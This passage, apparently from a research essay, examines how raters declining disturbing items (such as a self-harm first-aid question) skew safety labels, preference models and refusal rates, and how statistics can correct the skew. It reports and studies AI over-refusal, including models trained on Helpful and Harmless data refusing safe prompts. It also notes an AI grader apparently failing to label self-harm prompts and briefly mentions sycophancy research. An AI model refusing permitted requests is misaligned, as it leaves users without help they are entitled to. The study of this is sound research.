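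Other interviewees were lenient and stayed. P-3 and P-4 said that people should be free to say offensive things. P-9 called the idea of hate speech a thinly veiled attempt at censorship, but did the tasks as instructed because he wanted to be paid. All nine worked on MTurk mainly for money, and most put the task instructions ahead of their own opinions. For workers like these, what they think of the content has little effect on whether they agree to rate it or how they label it.

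### How long-serving raters change

Raters who stay may come to judge differently than they did at first. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews with content workers, P13 described becoming hardened to harmful material and said this could cloud a worker's judgment. A survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion. Others had become more sensitive and watchful in daily life, and P12 felt both hardened and hypersensitive. *HateBuffer* (2025), which tests a tool that softens hate speech before moderators read it, lists both reactions among the risks of repeated exposure, with some people gradually becoming emotionally numb and others reacting more strongly to stress.

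These reports describe how people feel, which doesn't directly determine how they label. A rater who has become numb to the self-harm item can still apply a rule that every such reply must mention a crisis line. Numbness should matter more when raters are judging how harmful they personally find something, because their reaction is then part of the answer.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who often see others targeted may be less likely to call comments toxic because they have become desensitised. But they surveyed each person only once, so the leniency may have come first, with people who are not much bothered by abuse continuing to use websites where they see a lot of it. Giorgi and colleagues similarly suspect that the young raters in their data were lenient because they were used to the language of social media. However, the young adults in Kumar and colleagues' survey were presumably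 just as used to it, and they were more severe.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to distinguish a change in those people from a change in who remains. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on designing better tools for moderators, notes that such studies of moderators are limited and turns to research on jobs such as emergency dispatch, journalism and child welfare. That research has found higher risks of secondary traumatic stress and compassion fatigue, a wearing down of the ability to care. These findings concern health and don't show whether a dispatcher or social worker comes to judge the same case differently.

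Experience can also change a rater's threshold without numbing them. P-4, an MTurk worker who had done this kind of work for less than a year, told Hettiachchi and colleagues that earlier tasks had "conditioned" her to assume that real hate speech involves a stated or implied call to violence. A rater who applies that standard to a new task will leave insults unlabeled that a newcomer would label, even if she still feels strongly about them.

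Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some workers' beliefs also changed. The effect on labels would depend on the belief. A moderator who came to accept a conspiracy theory after watching hundreds of videos about it would presumably stop marking it as misinformation, while one who came to suspect that predators were everywhere might start marking innocent conversations about children.

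One comparison in the chatbot study goes against the idea that familiarity makes people lenient. Google's own trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. The experts oversee safety evaluations and have probably seen more bad output than the average recruit, yet they were far stricter. But they also write the guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that untrained raters missed. If so, their training made them strict, and the comparison is weak evidence of how exposure affects untrained people.

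If a project's labels become more lenient over a year, the raters may have become desensitized, they may have learned a narrower definition of harm, or the stricter raters may have left. A developer that recorded who made each label can at least check whether the raters who left had judged more strictly than their colleagues on the same items.

### Too lenient or too severe

The argument that the remaining raters under-report harm holds only if people decline because they find the content objectionable and would also have objected to the output they were asked to judge. P-6 fits this description, and so might a parent who refuses to read about child abuse and would have rejected any reply that engaged with the subject. If the raters who stay become hardened to the content, that would also lead them to under-report harm. The argument's main weakness is that it equates being upset by content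 with judging it severely. Wang and colleagues' raters were sometimes frightened by images they considered harmless, and Munir and colleagues found no significant difference in harm ratings between people with and without personal experience of a topic.

The remaining raters would over-report harm only if people with strong feelings about the content were more likely to accept it, or if those who declined were unusually tolerant. The first condition has some support, but only from combining different studies. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been harassed judged content more severely, and Roath and colleagues found that people who had been abused were more willing to take on sensitive questions. Nobody measured both in the same people, and Roath and colleagues studied a survey, not a labelling task. The second condition would hold if people who share P-9's view of hate speech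 declined tasks about it as a waste of time, though P-9 himself accepted the paid work. Greater vigilance among long-serving raters would add to the over-reporting.

Both could happen in the same project. A warning might lead severe raters like P-6 to decline at the start, while some of those who accept become more watchful over the months. These effects could roughly cancel out in the overall share of content labeled harmful but still leave errors on particular kinds of content, because the raters who declined and those who changed may have cared about different things.

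The case for under-reporting matches what most people would guess, but the evidence for it is no stronger than for the opposite case. The measured differences between demographic groups are too small to produce much bias unless the groups also differ sharply in their willingness to rate disturbing content, and results for traits more closely related to declining are mixed. The bias could still be large if people decline for an unmeasured reason that also shapes their judgment, such as a religious conviction that a subject should not be discussed at all.

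When the task is to compare two replies, a missing rater's severity is also a poor guide to which reply they would have chosen. In the self-harm item, severe raters may disagree about whether the first-aid advice or the refusal is more harmful. Raters on both sides may find the item too painful to read, and the effect on the data depends on which view is more common among those who decline.

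## How the skew reaches preference models and refusals

When raters compare two replies, the effect of losing some raters depends on which reply those raters would have picked. Suppose everyone in the 100-rater example who calls the longer reply harmful prefers the refusal, and everyone else prefers the longer reply. Then 52 per cent of the target population prefers the refusal, but only 46.6 per cent of the raters who label the item do.

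### From percentages to refusals

Training turns those percentages into scores. The usual formula for predicting a rater's choice from two scores, called the Bradley–Terry model, also works in reverse. If p is the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B, the gap in scores that best fits their choices is

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. Let A be the refusal. If all 100 raters label the item, the refusal scores 0.08 higher than the longer reply. If only the 73 willing raters label it, the refusal scores 0.14 lower, and the preference model favours answering.

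Gaps this small can still matter, because training the assistant on the scores may magnify them. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training runs to its mathematical optimum,

odds of refusing after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

"Odds" here means the chance of the refusal divided by the chance of the longer reply. With β at 1, an assistant that started at even odds would refuse exactly as often as raters preferred the refusal. With a smaller β, it would favor the raters' preferred reply more strongly than the raters did. The table uses a β of 0.1, the value Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* to train small models directly on preference pairs.

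| Who labels the item | Prefer the refusal | Refusal's lead in score | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 raters | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| The 73 who accept in the original example | 46.6% | −0.14 | 20% |
| The 62 who accept if troubled raters are the willing ones | 58.4% | +0.34 | 97% |

A bias of 5.4 percentage points in the labels has changed the refusal rate by almost 50 points. Real training would rarely have this large an effect on a single item, because it usually stops short of the optimum and a preference model has to fit thousands of items at once. Random errors on different items then partly cancel out. But if the same kind of rater is missing from every self-harm item, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel.

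The last row shows the reverse case, in which troubled raters are more willing than the others to label the item. The refusal would have been preferred anyway, so the bias only makes the assistant refuse more consistently. It does more damage on requests that the target population would narrowly prefer the assistant to answer, where it can cause over-refusal even if every rater answers honestly. If 46 per cent of the target population would rather the assistant refused a nurse's question about signs of self-harm, the same 6.4-point shift raises that to 52.4 per cent. The refusal's lead goes from −0.16 to +0.10, and on the same assumptions the assistant goes from refusing 17 per cent of the time to refusing 72 per cent.

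### Shifted verdicts, missing items and lost disagreement

The calculation covers items that raters did label. Shifted labels like these should make a finished assistant consistently more likely to answer contested requests on some topics and to refuse them on others. Its responses to clear-cut requests would hardly change. An overall refusal rate could hide these shifts if topics moved in opposite directions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, breaks refusals down by the race, religion, gender or disability that a prompt targets, because overall toxicity figures hide differences between groups. To find the effects of letting raters decline, a developer would need a similar breakdown by topic and the target population's own judgments for comparison.

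The preference model still scores replies to very disturbing messages that nobody labelled, but it has to extrapolate from milder messages, so its errors should be erratic. The assistant might refuse one version of a request and answer another because the second contains a word that was common in harmless training examples.

Researchers can also keep the worst items out of the data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, let raters decline or withdraw without penalty, but the researchers had already read every example and removed content they considered unnecessarily graphic. This protected the raters, but it also meant that even the most willing of them never judged those items.

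*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how a shortage of examples affects a classifier. People and AI together labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, a little under half of them unsafe. Of the unsafe pairs, 72.5 per cent were moderate, 14 per cent severe and 13.5 per cent minor. A classifier trained on these labels correctly identified 85 per cent of the moderate pairs but only 64 per cent of the severe ones.

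The classifier did even worse on the minor pairs, identifying 47 per cent, so the cause may be rarity rather than severity. It also caught 94 per cent of unsafe pairs when it only had to separate safe from unsafe, which suggests that it mostly rated severe cases too low rather than labelling them safe. In this dataset, "severe" means harm to whole groups that requires a national or international response. One person's message about self-harm could be much harder to read and still be rated less severe.

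When a developer merges several votes into one, the training data shows less of the raters' disagreement. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the refusal and the developer keeps every vote, the refusal's lead in score is 1.39. If the developer keeps only the majority verdicts of three-person panels, 90 per cent of the verdicts favour the refusal, and the lead rises to 2.15. For the self-harm item, merging changes the unbiased lead from +0.08 to +0.12 and the biased lead from −0.14 to −0.21. An assistant trained this way would treat a divided question as more settled than the raters did. It would refuse flatly or answer without reservation when a careful reply might have satisfied both sides.

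Declining makes this worse because it shrinks a group that is already in the minority, so the group holds a majority on fewer panels. In the example, troubled raters make up 40 per cent of the pool and would hold a majority on 35 per cent of three-person panels. They make up only 22 per cent of those who accept the item, which gives them a majority on 12 per cent of panels. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, by Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, reports similar losses in real safety data, where the usual ways of merging labels erase differences between raters that depend on combinations of traits, such as race together with gender.

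### Removing inconsistent raters

No published dataset records how raters who declined would have labeled the content, but researchers can drop some raters from an existing dataset and see which labels change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They dropped raters for being inconsistent, not for being distressed or unwilling.

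To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater treated prompts on one theme no more alike than unrelated prompts, while a low ratio means the rater judged the theme consistently.

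The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Less consistent raters tended to give lower average harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

That figure may overstate the effect of the filter. In the underlying simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of steady raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The total of 28 is about 18.6 per cent of the dataset's 150 prompts, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons. If it does, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11 per cent of verdicts, which is still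 a lot for a change in panel membership.

Variance within a theme is also an imperfect measure of a rater's steadiness, because its prompts differ. A discerning rater might give 5 to a nurse's question about self-harm and 95 to a request for encouragement to do it, and so have a high variance, while someone who called everything about self-harm very harmful would look steady. Some of the link between steadiness and severity could therefore come from raters who condemn whole subjects.

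Other checks show real inconsistency too. One rater gave 45 to a question about household items people misuse for self-injury, in which the user explained that they wanted to avoid the risks. The same rater gave 0 to nearly the same question without the explanation.

The result is relevant to declining because it shows that a small panel's verdicts can depend heavily on which raters are in the pool, even when everyone has seen the same prompts. Filtering out inconsistent raters may also catch some who stay on a task but stop trying. Someone who clicks through upsetting items without reading them would rate them erratically, and a filter would remove them along with people who were merely unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, politics and experience of toxic content explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't predict from a rater's profile who would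 be filtered out. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better preference model.

### What raters had to choose from

Anthropic published the preference pairs from its early work as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues audited it to find out what a model could learn from it. They read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 replies in the harmless part that counted as the less harmful choice.

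Only 11.8 per cent of these were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful and were chosen because the other reply was worse. The paper's authors did the audit themselves and labelled each conversation once, so another team might classify some of them differently.

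Many of the raters therefore never had a good reply to choose. Including everyone who declined might have changed which of two harmful replies the raters picked, but it couldn't have taught a model what a considerate refusal looks like. The audit also doesn't show that the raters were lenient, since even a strict rater has to pick one when both replies are harmful.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models with little prior safety training and tested them on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Models trained only on the helpful part of the data refused almost nothing. Those trained on the full dataset refused many unsafe requests and a good number of safe ones. The researchers also trained versions on data that excluded every prompt mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

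| Model | Refuses safe requests, full data | Refuses safe requests, filtered data | Refuses unsafe requests, full data | Refuses unsafe requests, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The filtered versions are a rough stand-in for a dataset in which nobody labelled certain subjects. All three models refused fewer unsafe requests, and two of them also refused fewer safe ones. The filter both shrank the dataset and changed its content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

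In a further test, the researchers substituted different identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20 per cent that used the word "older". Refusal rates broadly matched how often a term appeared in the harmful conversations relative to the helpful ones. A model could also refuse safe prompts about other subjects that appear in training mainly through provocations. Self-harm might be one such subject if raters avoided ordinary questions about it.

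The refusal figures are imprecise because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches apologies from a model that hasn't understood. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data and in 0.1 per cent of replies from the version trained only on helpfulness. Some of the apparent over-refusal may be confused replies of the kind that raters had preferred to harmful ones.

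*SEAL* (2024), a second audit of the same dataset, found refusals in 4.8 per cent of the preferred replies and the same share of the rejected ones. This seems to conflict with the rise in refusals after training, but *SEAL* combines the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. Raters may have favoured refusals in one part and rejected them in the other, so that the two cancelled out.

### Training models on different groups of raters

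A more direct approach is to train otherwise identical models on labels from different people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies that a model without safety filtering had given to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

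The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White raters' ratings than for those trained on Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant, so the groups' views had carried over into the models.

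The effect was small, though. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Removing all the men or all the women also changes the rater pool far more than losing some of the raters who dislike a subject. If decliners differ from other raters only as much as men and women do, their absence should barely affect a finished model.

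How the developer combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating gave the 0.242 reduction, and averaging the ratings for each reply gave 0.229. Majority votes gave 0.158, one randomly chosen rating per reply gave 0.146, and using only replies on which all raters agreed gave 0.039. The last result partly reflects a shortage of data, because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the replies. The amount of data is a less likely explanation for the gap between averages and majority votes, since both give one label per reply. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects dissenting ratings.

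Ali and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and less toxic replies aren't necessarily more cautious. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) also trains models towards the views of groups divided by politics, gender, education and income, but measures flattery. Neither study divides raters by willingness to see disturbing content.

One experiment does change the labels and measure refusals, although an AI model supplied the judgments. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained a model on the same 465 preference pairs with two different sets of labels. For one set, the AI judge interpreted each prompt once and applied that reading to both replies, and for the other, it interpreted the prompt again alongside each reply.

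The first version refused 40.8 per cent of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, about three percentage points less than the second version. The researchers detected no difference in refusals of toxic prompts. They call the comparison exploratory, but it shows that relabelling a few hundred pairs can change over-refusal without visibly changing how a model responds to harmful requests. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed the change.

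Studies of finished models also find a skew, but can't trace it to its source. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that preference models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that instructing a model to take a group's point of view isn't enough to fix this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a review, cites research in which training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious adults. A finished model's opinions would look the same whether religious raters declined certain material, few religious people joined rating platforms, or the developer's instructions left no room for their views.

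### How much human labels still matter

Developers have handed much of the labelling to written policies and AI graders, which also spares people from reading the material. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the skew matters much in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its models, describes safety pairs that don't depend on a rater's choice. A safe reply ranks above an unsafe one if the prompt is harmful, and a safe answer ranks above a refusal built from a template if the prompt is safe. A classifier checks which replies are safe.

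Under this method, developers penalise the one-line refusal in the self-harm item as an over-refusal if they class the message as a safe prompt, but not if they class it as harmful. Someone has to make that judgement or train a classifier to make it.

Lyu and Rahmani publish all eight of their rules, so such choices are easy to see. An AI model records facts about the prompt and reply, such as the topic, whether the user asks how to do something and whether the reply contains useful information. The rules turn those facts into a verdict. In the self-harm item, the topic is sensitive and the user asks how to look after an injury. The longer reply contains useful information, so it would probably count as "harmful compliance", the lowest of five ranks. The one-line refusal would count as "justified refusal", the second highest.

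Applied this way, the rules would always favour the refusal, whatever 52 or 46.6 per cent of raters thought. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that their measure of useful information doesn't separate dangerous instructions from safe help. The result depends on the views of the two people who wrote the rules, not on any rater's reluctance. A developer can involve more people in writing the rules, though people can decline to take part in that too. The 2026 review describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write a model's principles. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions with no loss on standard tests.

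AI graders also have gaps and biases. Lyu and Rahmani's AI model failed to produce usable output for eight of 200 prompts, and all eight were self-harm prompts that human raters had marked as harmful. The model may have refused to process them, or the failures could have had a more ordinary cause, but either way the prompts went unlabelled. Oesterling and colleagues compared several AI graders on *BeaverTails* and found that any two disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the safety labels. The choice of grader therefore affects the labels, somewhat as the choice of human raters does.

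Developers often use people to set the standard that a grader follows. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a test that looks for harmful steps in models' written reasoning, researchers screened 12 candidates and kept eight, who labelled a sample and settled their disagreements with the researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences, using their labels as examples. Its mix of labels closely matched the mix in the human sample. The researchers treat this match as a sign of quality, which it is if the eight people judged well. But if they were unusually tolerant, the AI would have copied their tolerance across the whole dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise uses human-verified preferences to guide and check AI labelling on a larger scale.

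The large laboratories also still use raters directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes training meant to match a written constitution, but also states that Anthropic uses crowdworkers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It does not specify how much each contributes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less central as other training methods spread, but argue that people's judgments still determine what counts as acceptable or safe.

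In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, its policy experts describe an imagined user, a Claude model plays that user, and a rubric for each kind of risk determines the grade. Experts then read the transcripts. In the suicide and self-harm tests, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60 per cent of conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds) and in 94 per cent with the one used on Anthropic's own site. The 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of 14 points either way.

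The experts had to settle questions much like the one in the self-harm item. They considered the model improved because it less often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, which they describe as clinically contested. In a separate test of single requests, the model sometimes declined to name a drug dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and failed many such replies, even when they discouraged drug use. People who work with drug users might well have passed some of them.

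Over-refusal has become rare by Anthropic's measure. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without a system prompt and 0.34 per cent with one. On harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, the figures were zero and 0.45 per cent. These rates are far below the 16 to 34 per cent in Chehbouni and colleagues' small models, so this model is unlikely to have a large, general lean towards refusing. But the test includes only requests that Anthropic considers clearly appropriate to answer. Skewed labels have most effect on requests people disagree about, and a developer can't compute an over-refusal rate for those without first deciding whose view is right.

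OpenAI also reports fewer unnecessary refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month. Its harder safety tests use real user requests and attacks by human red teamers. If the red teamers can choose their subjects, as Anthropic's could in 2022, the tests may contain few attacks on subjects they prefer to avoid. A test set can also have the same gaps as the training data. If the raters who would have objected to the first-aid advice are missing from both, the assistant will learn to give the advice and the test will count it as correct.

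## Measuring and correcting the skew with statistics

Finished labels don't show who declined the work, so a developer who wants to know has to collect the evidence while raters are choosing what to accept. Much of this evidence is easy to collect because the labelling software already handles every offer and answer.

### Logging offers, skips and exits

A useful log has one line per offer. Each line records the rater, the item, the item's category (such as self-harm or sexual violence) and whether the rater labelled the item, skipped it, quit partway or never opened it. The self-harm item in the 100-rater example would produce 100 lines, 73 of them ending in a label. With thousands of items logged, the developer could work out willingness for each category and each rater.

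Items that a rater never opened need a separate code from items the rater saw and declined. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey about work during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The researchers could look up non-participants in official registers, which is rarely possible in survey research. Some non-participants seemed to have seen the invitation and found the payment too low, while others had never seen it. Both groups differed from participants in their work and earnings, but in opposite directions. A developer who grouped the two kinds of non-participant together might find that decliners look average because two real differences have cancelled out.

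The log also lets the developer compare the raters who labelled an item with everyone who received it. The developer can compare their age and gender, but their past judgments should be more informative. Suppose raters who skip self-harm items called 60 per cent of some milder items harmful, while raters who accept self-harm items called 45 per cent of the same items harmful. The self-harm labels are then probably too lenient, though a rater can be strict about one kind of harm and relaxed about another.

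The statisticians Matei and Ranalli use skipped survey questions in a similar way. They assume that whatever makes people leave some questions blank also makes people refuse whole surveys. They use the pattern of blanks to estimate each respondent's underlying willingness to respond, and from that the probability of taking part. A developer could rank raters by how often they skip and plot their judgments against that ranking. According to a comment on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025), if eager and reluctant people give the same average answer, the missing answers don't bias the average, but if the average changes with eagerness, the data is missing not at random. Raters who skip everything won't appear in the plot, so the developer has to assume that the trend extends to them.

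Raters should know before they start that the developer records skips and why it does so. The record shouldn't affect their pay or future work, because a rater who thinks it does will click through the item and leave a careless label. The record can also be very personal. Someone who skips only items about sexual assault has revealed something they may never have told an employer, so the developer should restrict access to the record and store it separately from raters' names.

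### Asking decliners about a milder version

A log contains no judgments from raters who declined an item. The developer can approximate those judgments by picking some of these raters at random and offering to pay them to judge a text summary of the item that leaves out the details of any injury.

Summaries may produce milder judgments than originals, so some of the raters who labelled the full item should judge the summary as well. Suppose 46.6 per cent of them called the longer reply harmful when they read the full item, but only 40 per cent do when they read the summary. Among the decliners, 60 per cent call it harmful from the summary. Adding the same 6.6 points gives an estimate of 66.6 per cent for how the decliners would have judged the full item, and the estimate for all 100 raters is

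0.73 × 46.6 + 0.27 × 66.6 = 52.0 per cent

This works only if softening the item changes both groups' judgments by the same amount. It may not, since the missing details could be what the decliners object to. If only 20 decliners answer, chance alone also gives the final figure a standard error of about three points, which is too large to confirm a 52 per cent majority. Some people will decline the summary too, and the developer will still know nothing about them.

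Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, discusses a proposal to choose some non-respondents at random and do whatever it takes to get their answers. He doubts that this is practical, because even academic surveys that spend months in the field struggle to reach a 40 per cent response rate. It would also be wrong with distressing material, because it would mean pressing people to read what they have already refused. A fair follow-up is a single invitation that describes exactly what the summary contains and that a rater can ignore without penalty.

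### Changing the offer at random

A developer can learn something about decliners without asking them anything by randomly splitting the raters into two groups and offering one group higher pay for the same item. The two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so if their labels differ, willingness to rate and judgment are probably related. Dutz and colleagues ran this test on the Norwegian survey and found substantial bias.

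In the example, 52 of the 100 raters would call the reply harmful, and 34 of them agree to label it. Of the 48 who would not call it harmful, 39 agree. Suppose a bonus triples everyone's odds of agreeing. About 44 of the 52 and 45 of the 48 then agree. Participation rises from 73 to 89 per cent, and the share of "harmful" labels rises from 46.6 to 49.8 per cent. Extending a straight line through those two points to full participation gives about 52 per cent, the true share.

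Extending the line can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the bonus brings in every untroubled rater and none of the troubled ones, the "harmful" share falls slightly, and extending the line to full participation gives about 44 per cent. Dutz and colleagues saw something similar in Norway, where higher payments brought in people who were even less like the non-participants than those who had taken part for less. A difference between the groups is good evidence of selection but much weaker evidence of what the missing raters think.

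The test also needs roughly 3,800 labels in each group, each from a different person, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 46.6 and 49.8 per cent. The labels could be spread across several similar items, but a project with three labels per item couldn't test each item separately. The test is otherwise simple to run. When Kern and colleagues compared screen layouts, they randomly assigned 917 Prolific members to the layouts and found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups.

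Varying the warning is less useful than varying the pay, because a warning can also change raters' judgments. It would also be unfair to withhold the warning from half the raters. Instead, everyone could get the full warning, and a random half could also get a prominent offer of other work at the same rate.

Bailey used almost this design in March 2019 with 3,573 members of a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. Half received political questions in the usual way, and 61 per cent answered. The others could first choose between politics, sport, films and health, and only 22 per cent chose politics and answered. In the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2023), Bailey reports that his university's ethics board exempted the survey from review. A developer shouldn't expect the same exemption for conversations about self-harm. Raters should know that offers and rates vary, and the bonus should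 be small enough that people short of money don't feel they have to accept work that will hurt them.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Even without a follow-up or an experiment, the counts in the log limit what share of raters could have said "harmful" if none had declined. In the example, 34 of the 100 raters said "harmful" and 27 declined. The share would be 34 per cent if none of the 27 would have said "harmful", and 61 per cent if all of them would have. The true share must lie within that range, however raters chose whether to decline.

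The width of the range always equals the share who declined, here 27 points, and hiring more raters who decline at the same rate won't narrow it. Because the range includes 50 per cent, the developer can't tell which verdict the majority would have reached. If the labels come from comparing the longer reply with the refusal, the refusal's score minus the longer reply's could be anything from −0.66 to +0.45, so the preference model might learn to favour either one.

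For other items, the bounds are narrow enough to determine the majority verdict. If ten of 100 raters decline and 30 of the remaining 90 say "harmful", the share of all 100 who would say "harmful" is between 30 and 40 per cent, so the missing answers could not change the majority verdict. But these bounds cover only the raters who were asked to rate the item. For the general public, the range runs from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, because most people were never asked.

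A developer who assumes that decliners would rate at least as severely as the raters who stay can narrow the range by raising its lower end from 34 to 46.6 per cent. But the evidence on severity is too mixed to justify that assumption. When Dutz and colleagues checked such methods against the Norwegian registers, the worst-case bounds contained the true value but were wide. Some narrower bounds missed it, and assumptions that had seemed weak sometimes led to badly wrong answers.

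### Weighting by known groups

Weighting can fully correct the skew in the example if the developer knows which raters are troubled. Inverse-probability weighting weights each label by one divided by its rater's willingness. An untroubled rater's label counts as 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and a troubled rater's as 1/0.40, or 2.5. The 22.8 "harmful" labels from untroubled raters then count as 24 and the 11.2 from troubled raters as 28, for a total of 52 out of 100.

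The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on 16 people. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted labels that would carry the same information is

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the 73 labels, this gives 10,000/163, or about 61. The loss grows quickly as willingness falls. If only 2 per cent of a group accepted an item, each label from that group would count 50 times, so one careless label could decide the result.

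Post-stratification gives the same 52 per cent without using the raters' rates of willingness. The developer weights each group's labels by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the labels. Troubled raters are 40 per cent of the population but 21.9 per cent of those who label the item, so their labels get a weight of 1.83 and the others' get 0.77. Both methods need at least one label from every group. They also require willingness to be unrelated to judgment within each group, which wasn't true in the harsher version of the example.

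Developers usually know raters' ages and genders but not how much an item troubles them. Weighting by age or gender as a stand-in for distress may remove little of the bias. Suppose 60 per cent of the troubled raters are over 40, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Weighting by age moves the estimate from 46.6 to 46.7 per cent, when the right answer is 52. If 90 per cent of the troubled raters and only 10 per cent of the others were over 40, the estimate would reach 49.6 per cent. That would remove just over half of the bias, but the majority verdict would still be wrong because the estimate would remain below 50 per cent.

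Real demographic traits are unlikely to track distress nearly that closely. In Roath and colleagues' survey, a history of abuse made a significant difference to who accepted the questions about sex, but gender did not. In the Norwegian survey, adjusting for many characteristics barely reduced the differences between participants and non-participants, and some common weighting methods made the bias worse.

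*Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) recommends adjusting for everything that could affect who responds, but warns that combining many traits leaves very few people in each cell. Five age bands, two genders and six levels of education make 60 cells, so an item labeled by 73 people has barely more than one rater per cell on average. It would probably help more to ask every rater beforehand how much reading about self-harm would trouble them. The developer could then use the answers to weight those who take part to match the whole rater pool. Weighting to match the general public would take a separate survey, because no census includes that question.

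### Copying labels to match the population

Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), a method from Eckman and colleagues, applies these weights to training data by copying labels. The developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant, and rounds them to whole numbers. Each label then appears in the training data that many times. PAIR works with any training software, including programs that don't accept weights.

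In the self-harm example, the weights of 0.77 and 1.83 become 1 and 2.4 after scaling. Rounding 2.4 to 2 means each troubled rater's label appears twice, which raises the "harmful" share to 50.8 per cent. Scaling the weights to 3 and 7 instead gives 51.9 per cent, closer to the result with exact weights, but at least triples the size of the dataset.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels for 3,000 tweets. In the balanced version, each tweet had six labels from people less inclined to call it offensive and six from people more inclined to do so. They then deleted three of the second group's labels for every tweet and used PAIR to copy the remaining three. They trained a language model on each version five times and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the share of people who had found each tweet offensive.

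For offensive language, data repaired with PAIR worked about as well as the balanced data, even when the two groups differed strongly. Models trained on unbalanced data made larger errors as the difference between the groups increased. For hate speech, PAIR gave no clear benefit across all tweets. Raters had marked only about one label in six as hate speech, and over much of the tested range even the balanced data produced larger probability errors than the other versions. PAIR seemed to help on tweets that divided raters almost evenly, where losing raters does the most harm.

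The simulation gave PAIR favourable conditions. There were only two groups, the researchers knew everyone's group and the population's exact mix, and nothing else caused the groups to differ. With real raters, a developer needs accurate personal details, and Huang and colleagues' survey suggests that raters may not give them truthfully. Eckman and colleagues also simulated each version of the data only once, so some of the unevenness in the hate speech results could be due to chance.

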